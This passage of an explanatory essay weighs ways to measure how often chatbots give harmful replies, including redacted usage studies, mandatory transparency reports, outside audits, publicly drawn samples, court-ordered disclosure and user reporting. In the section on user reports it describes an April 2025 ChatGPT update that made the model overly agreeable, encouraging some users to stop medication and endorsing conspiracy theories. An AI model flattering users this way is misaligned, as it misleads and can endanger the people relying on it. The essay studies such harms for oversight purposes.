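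Anthropic also decided what to withhold. It shared most categories that described misuse, but redacted or removed those that explained how users got around its safeguards. Among the open-ended groups it reviewed, the ones it redacted or removed for this reason accounted for 4.28 percent of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85 percent in Oxford's and 2.96 percent in METR's. It also removed one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading categories.

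These shares are small for a study of how people work with AI, but they could be a serious problem for a harm survey. The Stanford figure is 4,280 conversations per 100,000, about 110 times the 39 hateful outputs per 100,000 turns that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Many harmful outputs also probably occur in conversations where users defeated the safeguards. Anthropic could avoid most of this problem by withholding the descriptions of those conversations but publishing the number of harmful outputs in them.

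The researchers could check some parts of the process but had to trust Anthropic on others:

| Part of the study | What the researchers could check | What they had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Whether the stated size, dates and products suited their question | That Anthropic drew it at random from all eligible conversations |
| Labels | How their questions worked on WildChat, whose text they could read | Claude's answers about private conversations |
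| Redactions | The reason Anthropic gave for each one | That the hidden categories matched the reason |
| Results | Their own calculations, which others can repeat because Anthropic published the same data | That the system's output was complete apart from the stated redactions |

METR tested one kind of label, Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take, by comparing them with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. There is no similar outside record of which private replies were harmful, so checking harm labels would require someone to read conversations.

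Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, and is still deciding whether it can expand the program. A quarterly harm survey would be easier in one respect, because the questions would stay the same and the legal review would not have to start over each time.

### Mandatory transparency reports

One alternative is to require companies to publish harm rates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this proposal in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. They took the idea from social media companies, which regularly publish figures on harmful content. For each category of harm, an AI company would have to:

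- define the harm and explain how it detects it;
- report how often it occurred during the period;
- describe the safeguards against it and analyze how well they work;
- explain how it enforces its rules, if the harm comes from users breaking them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would start with general-purpose chatbots and products for high-risk areas such as medicine and law. For open models, the businesses that host them would report instead of the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies need to analyze only a small sample of conversations and that software can do much of the analysis, with experts judging the difficult cases. The sample would be small compared with a large product's traffic, but measuring a rare harm precisely could still take hundreds of thousands of turns.

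A reporting requirement would stop companies from hiding bad results, but they would still be measuring themselves. The requirement could even reward poor detection. Suppose two products both produce 39 hateful outputs per 100,000 turns, and neither company's grader raises false alarms. If one grader catches 90 percent of them and the other catches 30 percent, the first company would report 35 and the second would report 12, making the second product look three times as safe. The reports would also need to include each grader's error rates and the share of traffic that the sample covers.

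OpenAI has also called for comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, in a blueprint for a federal AI framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these requirements have prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. For harm rates, one is a shared set of definitions, since companies that define self-harm differently will publish figures that can't be compared.

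California has passed a narrower reporting law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. From July 2027, companies that operate companion chatbots must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include identifiers or personal information about users, and the office must post the data online.

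This protects privacy well but does not produce a harm rate. A referral is usually the right response, so the required count covers successes without the failures. A company that reports 1,000 referrals may have missed 100 users in danger or 9,000. An increase in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the software has become better at detecting them, or that the product has grown. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it limits the report to the listed items, so the public won't see how many cases the company missed.

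### What outside auditors would examine

Six AI companies promised independent audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack other systems.

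None of these layers requires a company to measure or publish how often users receive harmful outputs. An auditor could confirm that a filter works as designed without learning how much harm gets past it. The scope could still widen. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies plan to hire auditors by the end of December and set standards for their controls in January 2027. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticizes it for letting companies define the scope of their own oversight.

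An auditor could check a harm rate by working inside the company's secure systems, without any text leaving them. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users' occupations used a data clean room in a similar way, but an auditor checking harm labels would also have to read conversations there. At one minute per turn, one person would need about 12 weeks to get through the 29,000 turns that people would read in the earlier hate example.

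A quick spot check could reveal careless labeling, but it could not confirm the harm rate. If an auditor rereads 300 turns that the company labeled harmless and finds no mistakes, up to 1 percent of such labels could still be wrong. That is 1,000 per 100,000, about 26 times a harm rate of 39 per 100,000.

Auditing also reduces users' privacy because it adds another reader. Auditors can limit the number of users whose conversations are read by rereading turns from the company's own sample that its staff have already read, but they can't determine from those turns whether the company drew the sample fairly.

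### Letting a public body draw the sample

NAEP's separation between schools and samplers suggests a way to check the sample itself. A public body could draw it without holding any conversations:

1. The company lists every eligible turn under a random code, with its date and product but no text. It gives the public body the total and a digital fingerprint of the list, a short string that would change if anyone altered the list.
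2. The public body then generates a random number, which determines the codes in the sample. The company can't predict the number, so it can't remove awkward turns from the list in advance.
3. A grader labels the selected turns inside the company's systems. Readers working for the public body check the flagged turns and a random sample of the others.
4. The public body calculates the harm rate and publishes it, with its standard error and added noise, on a date fixed beforehand.

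The company could still leave turns off the list. The public body could compare the list's total with other records, such as the number of replies the company billed customers for. It could also have testers hold harmless conversations through ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know about. If the survey samples one conversation in 1,000, then 50,000 test conversations should put about 50 in the sample, give or take seven. Finding only 25 would suggest the list was missing about half of that kind of traffic. Planting conversations also helps attackers extract information from conversation summaries, so the company would have to agree to the test and the testers would have to follow strict rules.

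This arrangement would require legal authority over the companies and a permanent technical staff. The public body would not need to hold a central copy of the conversations, which would be an attractive target for hackers and government agencies.

### When a court orders disclosure

Courts can compel a company to hand over stored conversations even if it promised users that no outsider would read them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organizations brought related cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to measure how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September.

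The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had proposed that number after the news organizations asked for 120 million, but it later objected to handing over whole conversations and offered to search the sample for relevant ones. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample after removing identifying information, and in December refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order restricts who may see the conversations and how they may use them.

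Removing identifiers from that many conversations is unlikely to make all of them anonymous. If about 10 percent contained identifying information, as in Anthropic's test of Claude conversations, OpenAI would have had to redact about 2 million of them without missing any detail that could identify someone.

Someone suing the company over a death could have more reason to seek a harm survey's files than conversations alone, because the files would also contain labels such as "encouraged self-harm". Such lawsuits may be justified, and the records may be the best evidence a family can get. But the other users in the sample would not have agreed to have their conversations used as evidence in someone else's case, and a company's own survey has no protection equivalent to CIPSEA's limit on nonstatistical use.

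A company could reduce the privacy risk by deleting the sampled conversations soon after publication, much as NAEP's contractors destroy students' names, but then nobody could recheck a disputed figure. It could instead allow a fixed period for auditing, perhaps three months, then delete the text and keep only the totals. This might still fail, because a court can order a company to stop deleting records.

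### What a survey cannot do for the person harmed

NAEP can't help an individual child who can't read, because it reports no individual results and has no way to contact the family. Schools rely on teachers and their own tests for that. An anonymous harm survey would have the same limitation, so if its graders found a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, nobody could contact that user.

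Tracing the survey's results back to users would help few people. At GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate, a sample of 250,000 turns would include about nine unsafe replies on self-harm. The same rate across the 18 billion messages that ChatGPT users sent each week in mid-2025 would mean about 670,000 such replies a week. Contacting the nine users, possibly weeks after their conversations, would leave nearly everyone else without help. Users who knew that a survey could lead to a call might also stop telling the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts.

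That argument is less persuasive to a reader who has just seen a detailed plan for a suicide next week. A company could make an exception for immediate danger, but it would have to keep a link between sampled turns and accounts, and tell users about the link. A better approach is to detect danger during the conversation, when the product can still offer a crisis line. The survey can then measure how often detection fails.

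### Reports from users

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a bad experience. The organization running the system, which could be the AI company, a business customer or an outside body, would look for patterns in the reports and act on them.

Their main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it too agreeable. The updated model encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not foreseen the problem, but users posted examples on social media, and the company withdrew the update by April 29. A survey with a fixed list of harms could have missed the new behavior if none of its definitions covered it.

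Social media is an unreliable way to collect such reports because funny or shocking failures spread fastest. Dai and colleagues contrast the April update with accounts on Reddit of people who developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Those accounts were at least as serious, but OpenAI made no comparable public response to them. One reason may be that withdrawing an update was a much easier fix.

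Organized reporting can help identify who is at risk, as the US system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects shows. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccinations. Later analysis of the reports suggested that the higher risk was limited to younger men. Officials investigate side effects that people report more often than expected, because a report alone doesn't prove that the vaccine was the cause.

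Reports alone can't provide a harm rate because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Suppose adults submit 100 reports about a chatbot and teenagers submit 50. If adults report one incident in 10 and teenagers one in 50, there were 1,000 incidents among adults and 2,500 among teenagers, even though teenagers submitted half as many reports.

A survey can supply the missing number by estimating how many incidents occurred. If it estimates 20,000 incidents in a quarter and users submitted 400 reports, users reported about 2 percent of incidents. If reports double the next quarter while the estimate stays the same, people are probably reporting incidents more often. Reports can also reveal new harms to define and count in the survey. They let people ask for help, too, and leave contact details if they want a reply.
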